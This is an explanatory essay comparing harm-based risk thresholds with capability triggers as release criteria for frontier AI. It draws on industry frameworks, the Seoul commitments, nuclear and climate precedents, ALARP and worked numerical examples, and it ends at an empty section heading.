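# Harm limits and capability triggers as safety thresholds for advanced AI

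## Two ways to say when an AI system is safe enough

A safety threshold for an advanced AI system is a line that a developer or government draws in advance. Once the system crosses it, nobody may continue developing or releasing it without extra precautions. There are two main ways to draw this line. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood of harm of a given severity, such as no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 or more people. A *capability trigger* is an ability, named in advance, that requires the developer to have specified safeguards in place once a model has it. Companies usually call this a capability threshold. Governments also use a cruder measure, the *compute threshold*, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. All of these apply to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and to severe harms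 such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

### One release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. In tests, the model can carry out parts of a cyberattack. It finds weaknesses in a corporate network and writes code that exploits some of them, but it usually gets stuck before it controls the whole network. Defenders would pay for the same skills. The company has to decide whether to release the model.

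Under a risk threshold, the company has to estimate how much damage the release would add. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a possible limit: the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Much of the answer depends on facts outside the model, namely how many criminals would use it and how well their targets defend themselves. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks attempted each year by the share that succeed and the harm each success does, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI.

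To use invented figures, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million a year. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $225 million, so the release adds $125 million. A limit of $100 million of added damage a year would rule it out. Anterola and colleagues also scale the result up or down depending on how the model is released. If selling only to vetted customers halved the exposure, the added damage would fall to $62.5 million and the company could go ahead. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then copy and alter) could push the figure well above $125 million.

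Under a capability trigger, the company skips most of this and tests whether the model fits a description. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy rated a model "High" for cyber if it removed bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could qualify if it automated whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automated the work of finding and using software flaws that matter in practice. The model in the example does only parts of an attack, so it probably fails the first test, but it may well meet the second. If it does, the policy requires safeguards no matter how few criminals would use the model.

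Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold combines the two approaches. A model crosses it if it provides enough *uplift* with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. They add that Anthropic had no cyber threshold after it dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. Whether a model can be released therefore depends a good deal on which company developed it.

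Whichever threshold the company uses, it needs a *safe state*, the set of conditions under which a developer or regulator accepts that an activity may continue. With a risk threshold, the condition is that estimated harm is below the limit, and in the simplest version the company may achieve this by any means. With a capability trigger, the condition is that the model lacks the named capability, or has it but the safeguards are working. *Safeguards* are measures that prevent a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access and protecting the weights from theft. A developer's published policy on severe risks, including its thresholds and safeguards, is its *frontier safety framework*.

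### From compute to capability to risk

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models give people more means of doing harm. Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder still, but each is closer to what people care about.

Compute is a useful measure for lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a threshold that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gives as current. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In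 the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds were ways to identify models that need scrutiny, and neither determined whether a model could be released.

Compute is only a rough guide even for that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the large developers' industry body, acknowledges that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems to be built with less compute than previously thought, and that a big model may have only benign abilities. A regulator could tell from a compute count that the hacking model's developer must file paperwork, but not whether the model can break into anything.

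Testing a capability gets closer. Developers do this with *model evaluations*, which range from exam-style questions to simulated networks that the model has to attack. An evaluation leaves out everything around the model. Koessler and colleagues list the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. If every company patched its software, the hacking model would score the same on a fixed test but do much less damage.

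Safety thresholds are ultimately meant to limit risk, but Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. They consider risk estimates the ideal basis for decisions, but not yet mature enough to be the only one. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, though its members are the companies that stricter thresholds would bind. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also favoured different metrics for different kinds of threshold, and warned that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold.

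Some thresholds fall between the two categories. Meta's February 2025 framework lists intolerable outcomes and scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This test is closer to a harm limit than a trigger based on capability alone, but it still doesn't require a probability estimate.

### Where limits on harm come from

Numerical limits on harm are much older than modern AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method behind them to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, particularly the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human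 errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through each safety system that might or might not function. The analysts gave each step a probability and combined the probabilities along the branches to estimate how often to expect a catastrophe. A regulator can compare that estimate with a limit.

Aviation regulators use the same kind of limit, such as a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. A stricter idea, the guardrail, comes from environmental policy. The German Advisory Council on Global Change defined it as a level of damage that no benefit elsewhere can make up for.

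Whether the method carries over to AI is disputed. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose models working in open-ended settings, where a failure may not look like a failure. Experts raised similar doubts at a workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the 2025 AI Action Summit, which people from the nuclear and aviation industries also attended. The OECD's account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records two worries, that there is little data on past incidents and that the systems are general-purpose. It also records the reply that nuclear power was itself still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That reply answers the worry about data better than the worry about generality, because even a new kind of reactor has a single purpose.

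### Where capability triggers come from

Capability triggers for AI are recent. In September 2023 ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR, proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes it, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. A good policy would name the dangerous capabilities, the protections each one requires, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections lag behind (including a pause if necessary) and a way for outsiders to check.

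The attraction was partly political, because people who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought it too early to worry could sign the same document, which would bind them only if the capabilities arrived. METR wrote that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies along these lines in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, compared these first frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Anthropic defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, each with stricter security and safety measures than the one below. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. It would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were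 in place, and develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind named "critical capability levels" but would decide case by case which measures each level required.

All three take the form of an *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. Karnofsky's primer did the most to spell out this idea, and it credits the term to an earlier paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). That paper urged companies to make "if-then" commitments that tied specific safety measures to specific "red-line capabilities", as a stopgap until regulation was ready.

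Karnofsky's worked example shows how detailed a trigger can be. The trigger is an AI that could advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The attacker has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. The trigger includes a probability, but only the probability that one assisted attacker succeeds. A risk threshold would also have to cover how many such attackers exist and how many people would die.

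### What the Seoul commitments asked for

In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) at the AI summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to monitor how close its models came to those thresholds, explain how it had chosen them and take input from trusted actors, including its home government. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

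All of that wording is about risk. However, a note at the end of the text lets signatories define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided it is possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached. A company can therefore meet the wording with either kind of threshold. Governments made a looser promise. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

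The companies mostly chose capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of the resulting policies and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found capability thresholds in nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks. Where a company does put a number on harm, the number may have little effect on its capability thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or at economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only partial credit for this definition, noting that the company had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to it.

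### The order of decisions

Anyone setting a threshold, or judging one that a company has published, faces several decisions, and the early ones constrain the rest. The first is whether benefits, such as the defensive uses of the hacking model, can justify more harm, or whether the limit should be *non-compensable*, meaning that no benefit excuses a breach. The next is what to count (deaths or dollars, per incident or per year) and how much of it to allow. Koessler and colleagues point out that this also means deciding how much weight to give the cost of precautions and what to do when the figures are uncertain.

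A limit on harm is of little use until somebody can estimate whether a system exceeds it. That takes a *risk model*, a chain of estimated steps from an AI system's capabilities to harm in the world. When the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the system exceeds the limit, whoever sets the threshold also needs capability triggers, and may try to derive them from the limit. Companies that began with triggers still accept some level of risk with every release, whether or not they have put a figure on it.

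A trigger then needs tests that show whether a model has reached it, even when the model performs worse in the test than it would in use. It also needs rules for who acts on the result and how fast, and a way to make a company keep its promise when a competitor has made none. Some harms may fit neither kind of threshold. Karnofsky himself doubted that if-then commitments suit risks that build up through many small incidents, where there may be no single capability to name in advance.

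## Deciding whether benefits may offset harm

Anyone who sets a limit on harm must decide whether a large enough benefit can justify exceeding it. Most economic analysis assumes it can. The best-developed version of the opposite view comes from environmental policy, in the "guardrails" of the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of scientists that advises the German government.

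### Guardrails and tolerable windows

According to WBGU's *Human Progress within Planetary Guard Rails* (2014), a guardrail has to be a threshold that scientists can express as a number. The best-known example is the limit of 2 °C on global warming since pre-industrial times. Even large benefits elsewhere can't make up for crossing it, so a country can't justify burning the coal that takes the world past 2 °C by pointing to the factories and jobs it supports.

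In *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century*, Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003) explain how the council arrived at its 2 °C limit. Over the past several hundred thousand years, the global mean temperature peaked at about 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial level. The council took this as the top of the range that had shaped today's climate and human development, and added half a degree because people can now adapt better. It also limited the rate of warming to 0.2 °C per decade, because it estimated that climate change would be intolerable if it cost more than 5 percent of the world's annual output. Graßl and colleagues expected substantial damage even below the 2 °C limit.

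These numbers involve a good deal of judgement, which WBGU acknowledges by comparing guardrails to speed limits. Researchers can measure the effects of driving through a town at 40, 50 or 60 km per hour, but somebody still has to choose the limit. WBGU wants scientists to propose guardrails and politicians to set them through a democratic process.

The *tolerable windows* approach uses guardrails to choose policies. In 1999, *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, started from the climates that people could tolerate and calculated which emissions paths would lead to them, whereas many climate studies start from a policy and calculate the damage. With warming capped at 2 °C, total carbon dioxide emissions could never exceed about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon. With the cap on warming of 0.2 °C per decade added, and assuming that emissions change smoothly,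 the total could be at most 370 billion tonnes by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100.

Petschel-Held and colleagues call their limits "knock-out criteria" because a policy that breaks one is rejected, however well it does on the others. The criteria can also cover harm caused by precautions, so a plan that protects the climate but leaves people without basic energy would fail too. Governments can then choose among the remaining, acceptable policies on other grounds, such as cost.

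### Two decision rules

For a company or regulator deciding about an AI system, the disagreement comes down to two rules.

| | Net-benefit rule | Limit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest | B − E[D] | B |
| Condition | none | P(D > L) ≤ e, for every kind of damage |

B is the value of the benefits and D is the damage. E[D] is the expected damage, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability. L is the level of damage that counts as intolerable, and e is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Deaths, economic losses and infrastructure failures can each have their own L and e. The condition applies to each kind of damage separately, so a model that is very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon is not allowed a higher risk of cyberattacks in return.

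The limit rule needs e because a ban on any chance of a breach would rule out every option. Releasing a capable model always carries some chance, however small, of contributing to a catastrophe. Withholding it does too, since the model might have helped somebody prevent one. Similarly, *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, says that nobody can entirely remove the risk of a workplace activity without stopping the activity. Petschel-Held and colleagues faced a similar objection about the climate, where natural variation might break a limit even without pollution. One of their remedies was to limit the probability of failure. Their example is Dutch law, which they describe as giving citizens a right to protection from a once-in-a-hundred-years flood, but hardly from the biblical Deluge.

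The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a release is worth $200 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, which means 1,000 expected deaths. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values each prevented death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, so the expected deaths cost $14.2 billion. The net benefit is $185.8 billion, and the net-benefit rule permits the release. It would still permit it if the chance were 1 in 75.

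Now suppose lawmakers limit the chance of more than 100,000 deaths to 1 in 100,000. The release carries a hundred times that chance, so the limit rule forbids it, and would still forbid it if the benefit rose to $2 trillion.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the price of a life, which would have to reach $200 million, about 14 times the official figure, before the net-benefit rule blocked the release. Officials developed such figures for decisions like whether to improve a road, and it's not obvious that they apply to a million deaths at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE used a value of about £1 million, borrowed from the appraisal of new road schemes, but considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people are strongly averse. Someone who likes the net-benefit rule but dislikes its result here could therefore raise the price. That wouldn't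 create a limit, because a large enough benefit would still justify the release.

The rules also differ on how much to spend on safety. Suppose the developer could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 with safeguards that cost $100 billion. Under the limit rule, the developer could release the model with the safeguards and still gain about $100 billion. Under the net-benefit rule, the safeguards would be a waste of money because they would prevent only about $14 billion of expected harm.

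### ALARP, the usual compromise

British safety regulation combines a limit with a weighing of costs. HSE first published its approach in 1988, for nuclear power stations. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the purpose was to stop treating things as either safe or not safe. The framework divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, while those in the bottom region are so small that HSE wouldn't usually ask for further reductions. In between, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, as long as whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

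The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be.

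ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the developer in the example has installed its safeguards and reached the 1 in 100,000 limit, which leaves 10 expected deaths. A further precaution would halve that chance and so prevent five expected deaths, worth $71 million. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer would adopt the precaution only if it cost less than that. Under ALARP, the developer might have to adopt it even at $150 million, though probably not at $10 billion. The limit rule would require nothing more, since the release already complies. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it allows a greater disproportion when the initial risk is larger.

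HSE combined the two approaches because it saw faults in both. A rule based purely on everyone's right to a certain level of protection tends to make analysts assume unrealistic worst cases, so they overestimate risks and demand precautions at disproportionate cost. A rule based purely on costs and benefits has no upper limit on risk, and HSE believed society finds some risks unacceptable, including some with consequences so extreme that even a tiny likelihood is too much. However, even an activity in HSE's top region may continue for "exceptional reasons", so its benefits may still count. HSE also describes its numerical limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

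Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), finds the same structure in European AI law. He compares the Act's prohibited uses, such as social scoring by governments, to ALARP's unacceptable region. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, correspond to the middle region, where developers must reduce the risk but don't have to eliminate it. The prohibitions are non-compensable, meaning that a company can't justify a prohibited use by its benefits. But the comparison is only partly helpful, because the prohibitions apply to particular uses and none of them limits the probability of a catastrophe. The ban on live facial recognition by police also has exceptions for serious crimes, terrorist threats and missing people.

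### Why some limits should not bend

Part of the case for a non-compensable limit is that some losses are irreversible. An investor who takes many small gambles with good odds can expect the wins to cover the losses, but nobody can make up for a million deaths or recall a model's weights after publishing them. Risk also accumulates across companies. If 100 releases each carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the chance that at least one did so would be nearly 10 percent. The net-benefit rule would have approved every release when applied to one at a time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per release would reduce the combined chance to about 1 in 1,000.

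Planetary boundaries are limits on human pressure on the Earth's natural systems, similar to WBGU's guardrails. In *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries*, Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues (2023) accept that a proper damage estimate could in theory include irreversible losses, as an economist might object. In practice, they argue, analysts can include only damages for which they have good evidence, and they leave out possible catastrophes to which they can't assign a probability. The result looks like a complete account of costs and benefits but is too favourable to the harmful activity.

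Consent also matters, because the $200 billion goes to the developer and its customers, while many of the people who might die would be neither. Money can at least partly compensate survivors for a loss, but it can't compensate the dead. HSE recognises a version of this concern, since its upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. However, a literal requirement of consent would give every person on Earth a veto over every release. A limit that a legislature sets in advance is a weaker substitute, and it leaves out people in other countries. Lack of consent is also an objection to delaying a release, because patients who would die without a new medicine haven't consented to the delay.

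The last argument concerns motivated reasoning. Under the net-benefit rule, a company that wants to release a model can exaggerate the benefits, understate the danger, or do a little of both without noticing. Under the limit rule, exaggerating the benefits doesn't help, so all the pressure falls on the estimate of the danger. A company that badly wants to release would have to lower that estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which may not be very hard while risk estimates for AI are so unreliable. A limit therefore protects much better against motivated reasoning if someone other than the developer makes the estimate.

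### What a limit costs

The most serious objection to the limit rule is that people lose the benefits. Suppose that all $200 billion of value in the example came from new medicines. At $14.2 million per life, this is equivalent to preventing about 14,000 deaths. The rule would give up that benefit to avoid 1,000 expected deaths, which is difficult to justify as the safe choice.

Defenders of the limit can reply that the loss is often smaller than it looks. The company might add safeguards and release the model a year later, in which case patients lose a year of benefits. It might also give the model only to vetted medical researchers. If neither option works, patients go without the benefits, and anyone who supports a non-compensable limit has to accept that loss.

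Sureth and colleagues suggest measuring that loss by the cost of precaution, which is the difference between the best outcome without the limit and the best outcome within it. In the example, the release without safeguards has a net benefit of $185.8 billion and the release with them about $99.9 billion, so the cost of precaution is about $86 billion. If no safeguard could bring the risk under the limit, the cost would be the whole $185.8 billion. Sureth and colleagues consider the limit worthwhile if society would pay at least the cost of precaution to stay out of danger. They doubt that anyone can measure this willingness accurately and leave the decision to a political process.

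This is a substantial concession, because if a government may reject a limit that costs too much, benefits can still offset harm when the government sets the limit. But the company can't reopen the question when it has a product to sell. This restriction still seems worth having, and it is probably the most that a non-compensable limit can achieve in a democracy, where a later parliament can always change the law.

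Sureth and colleagues also offer a better version of the limit rule. Their version maximises benefits minus damages among the options that stay within the limit, so it weighs ordinary harms against benefits and reserves the limit for catastrophes. The simple version ignores any damage below L. Suppose two releases both comply, but one brings benefits of $200 billion and causes $150 billion of ordinary fraud, while the other brings $190 billion and causes $5 billion. The simple version favours the first because its benefits are higher. Theirs favours the second, which leaves society $185 billion better off instead of $50 billion.

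They are less convincing on benefits that nobody can predict. They admit that practical cost-benefit analysis leaves out both catastrophes and "miracles" because there is too little evidence about either. Their case for caution assumes that society cares more about avoiding catastrophes than about gaining miracles. That may be reasonable for pollution, since few people expect a miracle from emitting more carbon, but people who expect AI to cure most diseases would dispute the assumption for AI.

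### The cliff at the limit

A strict limit also treats nearly identical cases very differently. A release with a 1 in 99,000 chance of disaster fails, while one with a 1 in 101,000 chance passes, even though no one could measure the difference. Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that a hard limit makes sense for maximising overall welfare only if damage rises extremely fast just beyond it, and that scientists couldn't yet say reliably where such points in the climate were. They defend the approach by arguing that people often look for an option that is good enough on everything that matters, without being able to say which one is best, and that governments had already agreed on environmental limits in this way. The treaty to protect the ozone layer, for example, did not rest on a detailed comparison of costs and benefits.

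Sureth and colleagues would place the limit more precisely, at the point beyond which researchers can no longer assign probabilities to catastrophic outcomes. Economists can reliably weigh costs and benefits only up to that point. When researchers can't observe the danger directly and have to rely on a proxy, Sureth and colleagues would set the limit lower, with a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the proxy is and how averse society is to the risk. They accept that the limit's exact location remains somewhat arbitrary.

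This answer is harder to apply to AI. A limit on atmospheric carbon works even when nobody knows the probability of disaster, because people can measure the carbon. A limit on the probability of harm from AI depends on a probability that nobody knows. The closest equivalent to a carbon limit would be a limit on something developers can measure in a model, such as its ability to carry out a cyberattack. The economists' best defence of a hard limit therefore supports capability triggers at least as much as it supports limits on the probability of harm.

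### When every option breaks a limit

There may also be no available option that satisfies every limit. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, while withholding it leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a terrible pandemic that the model would have helped doctors contain. If the limit for each is 1 in 100,000, both options exceed it. A developer can face the same problem when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

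Climate policy came close to facing this problem. Graßl and colleagues calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million would keep warming within their limits only if a doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by no more than 2.0 °C. The accepted range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so the plan might well have failed. They recommended aiming below 450 parts per million at first, and going lower if the climate proved more sensitive. For guardrails already crossed, WBGU says only that the world must take measures to get back within them.

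The limit rule therefore needs a fallback, preferably one agreed in advance. A reasonable one would be to choose the option that exceeds its limit by the smallest factor, and to return within the limit by a fixed date. In the example, withholding the model exceeds the pandemic limit tenfold, while releasing it exceeds the cyber limit a hundredfold, so the developer should withhold it. This trades one harm against another, as HSE does when it considers whether banning one solvent would lead factories to use a more hazardous one. But it still keeps profits out of the comparison, which was the limit's main purpose. A regulator could also avoid the problem by counting only the risk that a developer's own model adds, since withholding a model adds none. That would make the limit easier to satisfy, but it would leave the pandemic risk out of the decision.

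### Whether defences can cancel out attacks

Many AI systems help both attackers and defenders. A developer may argue that its model prevents more damage than it causes and that a regulator should judge the model on the difference. This is sometimes a fair way to estimate the harm, but it can also be a way of letting benefits compensate for harm.

Suppose that releasing a model gives criminals a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down a country's electricity for weeks. If the grid's operators use the same model to find and fix the weaknesses that the criminals would have exploited, the chance might fall to 1 in 5,000. The developer may use the lower figure because the blackout has become less likely. If the model also saves banks $20 billion a year in fraud, the chance of a blackout stays the same. The developer may not count those savings against the risk, because a non-compensable limit does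 not allow a benefit in one place to offset a danger in another.

Calculations that use averages can easily obscure this distinction. One example is the cyber formula of Anterola and colleagues, which compares expected damage with and without the AI. AI defences might stop enough routine attacks to cut average losses from $10 billion to $8 billion a year, while the chance of a single attack costing more than $100 billion rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The AI would pass the net-benefit rule because average losses fall, but it would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an attack that large.

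Offsetting is harder to judge when lives are at stake. If AI defences prevent ten deaths in hospitals in one country and AI attacks cause eight in another, the total has fallen by two. A limit on total deaths would count this as an improvement, but a limit based on each person's right to protection would not, because people in the second country are in more danger than before. Whoever writes the limit has to specify which kind it is. It would also make sense to count only defences already in use, since attackers can start using a new model on the day of its release, while hospitals and power companies may take months to fix their systems.

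### Oxford's Silicon Boundaries

*Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, borrows the language of planetary boundaries but allows benefits to offset harm. It aims to help investors, companies and governments judge how much AI a society can absorb, and it defines its boundaries as the thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. WBGU would instead set the limit at the point where no benefit could make up for the damage.

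The Oxford definition could even be more permissive than the net-benefit rule, depending on how one reads it. Suppose each unit of AI use brings a benefit of 20, and total harm equals the square of the number of units used. At 10 units, the benefit is 200 and the harm is 100, which gives the highest possible net benefit of 100. At 20 units, the benefit and the harm are both 400. If the boundary is where total harm overtakes total benefit, it lies at 20 units, where society is no better off than it would be without any AI. It lies at 10 units, the same level as under the net-benefit rule, if it is instead the point where one more unit does more harm than good.

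The group shares some of WBGU's concerns. It describes trust between people, working institutions and broad economic participation as preconditions for everything else, and warns that crossing a boundary may cause irreversible change. These would be good reasons to make at least some limits non-compensable. But it also counts using too little AI as a loss, because society would miss out on benefits and investors would lose money on data centres built for greater demand.

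Its boundaries can also move. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group contrasts them with climate thresholds, which depend on physics. A society could safely use more AI if it had stronger regulation, better training and sturdier institutions, and less if its safeguards weakened. This seems right for harms such as job losses, because the damage depends heavily on how governments respond. But a company close to a boundary could also argue that society has adapted and the boundary should move. The first version of the framework lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, from political stability to mental health, but the group is still working out where the thresholds lie.

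## Choosing the measure of damage and the limit

A company or government that wants to limit harm has to say exactly what it limits. For example, a rule might allow a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 or more people. Its writers would have to choose to count deaths, group them by incident and measure the risk over a year. They would also have to decide which deaths to blame on the AI, and whether the 1 in 5,000 covers one model or every model on the market. The unit and the counting rules make up the *damage metric*. A developer can sometimes turn a fail into a pass by changing the metric, without making the model any safer.

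### Deaths, injuries and dollars

Deaths are a common unit because they are easy to count and hard to dispute, but they leave out much of the harm. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a city's hospitals for a week, killing 30 patients and seriously injuring 400. A limit on incidents with 50 or more deaths would not cover this attack. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts deaths and serious injuries together, which gives a total of 430, far above the law's figure of 50.

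Counting deaths and injuries together gives an injury the same weight as a death, which few people would accept if they thought about it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* instead puts a monetary value on a major injury by comparing how society rates it against the risk of death. But HSE also says there are no agreed weights for some comparisons, such as a child's death against an elderly person's. Setting separate limits for deaths, injuries and financial losses avoids most of the argument over weights.

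Safety regulators also distinguish the risk to one person from the risk of many people dying together. HSE's upper limit on the risk to one person is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It regards 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both. The upper limits rarely matter in practice, because even in British farming, forestry and fishing, only about 1 worker in 13,000 was killed in 1999/2000.

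They would matter even less for AI. If a system exposed all of Britain's roughly 70 million people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, it would meet the individual limit but kill about 7,000 people a year. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, makes the same point with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars, a death is rare. With 10 million, there are about 100 deaths a year, although each driver is as safe as before.

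An AI developer therefore needs a limit on the total, and probably one for individuals as well, so that it can't concentrate the danger on a few people. Engineers often confuse the two. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes people who mistakenly divide the individual limit by ten because ten workers are in the building. Each worker's tolerable risk is the same however many others are exposed.

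### One incident, one year or one conversation

A limit on single incidents misses harm spread across many small ones. If criminals used a model in 500 separate attacks on clinics and each attack killed one patient, no incident would come close to a limit of 50 deaths. A limit on the yearly total would catch this. However, society has a chance to react to small incidents, since the developer could cut off the criminals after the tenth attack. There is no such chance with a single attack that kills 500 people, which is a good reason to limit large incidents separately.

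The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance on aircraft systems, instead uses the average probability of a failure per flight hour. This suits aircraft because the people at greatest risk are on board and face the risk only while they fly. The closest equivalent for AI might be the risk per conversation. At a billion conversations a day, a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per conversation would mean about one catastrophe a day, even though the limit sounds as strict as aviation's. Most of the victims would have taken no part in the conversation. A yearly limit is better because the developer has to meet it however popular the model becomes.

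Even a yearly limit can allow a large total risk if the model stays in use for a long time. A 1 in 5,000 chance per year becomes about 1 in 250 over 20 years. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw the model if the danger grows, but one that publishes the weights can't recall the copies. For published weights, it would therefore make sense to limit the risk over the whole period in which people are likely to use them, although any estimate of that period would be rough.

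### Compared with what

Criminals and terrorists caused harm before AI, so most proposals count only *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. Deciding what already exists is difficult because a developer could compare its model with a world that has no AI, with the world just before the release, or with a world in which competitors are about to release something similar.

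The last two options let the total risk rise over time. Suppose each new model may raise the existing chance of a biological attack by at most 10 percent. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the chance is about 2.6 times its starting level, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let them all weaken their standards together.

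The companies have a point, because blocking one model does little good if customers can get the same abilities elsewhere. But every company can use that argument about every other company, so the accepted level of risk can keep rising. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, prevents this, though the last developer to arrive may find that earlier ones have already used up the allowed increase in risk.

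### Where other industries got their numbers

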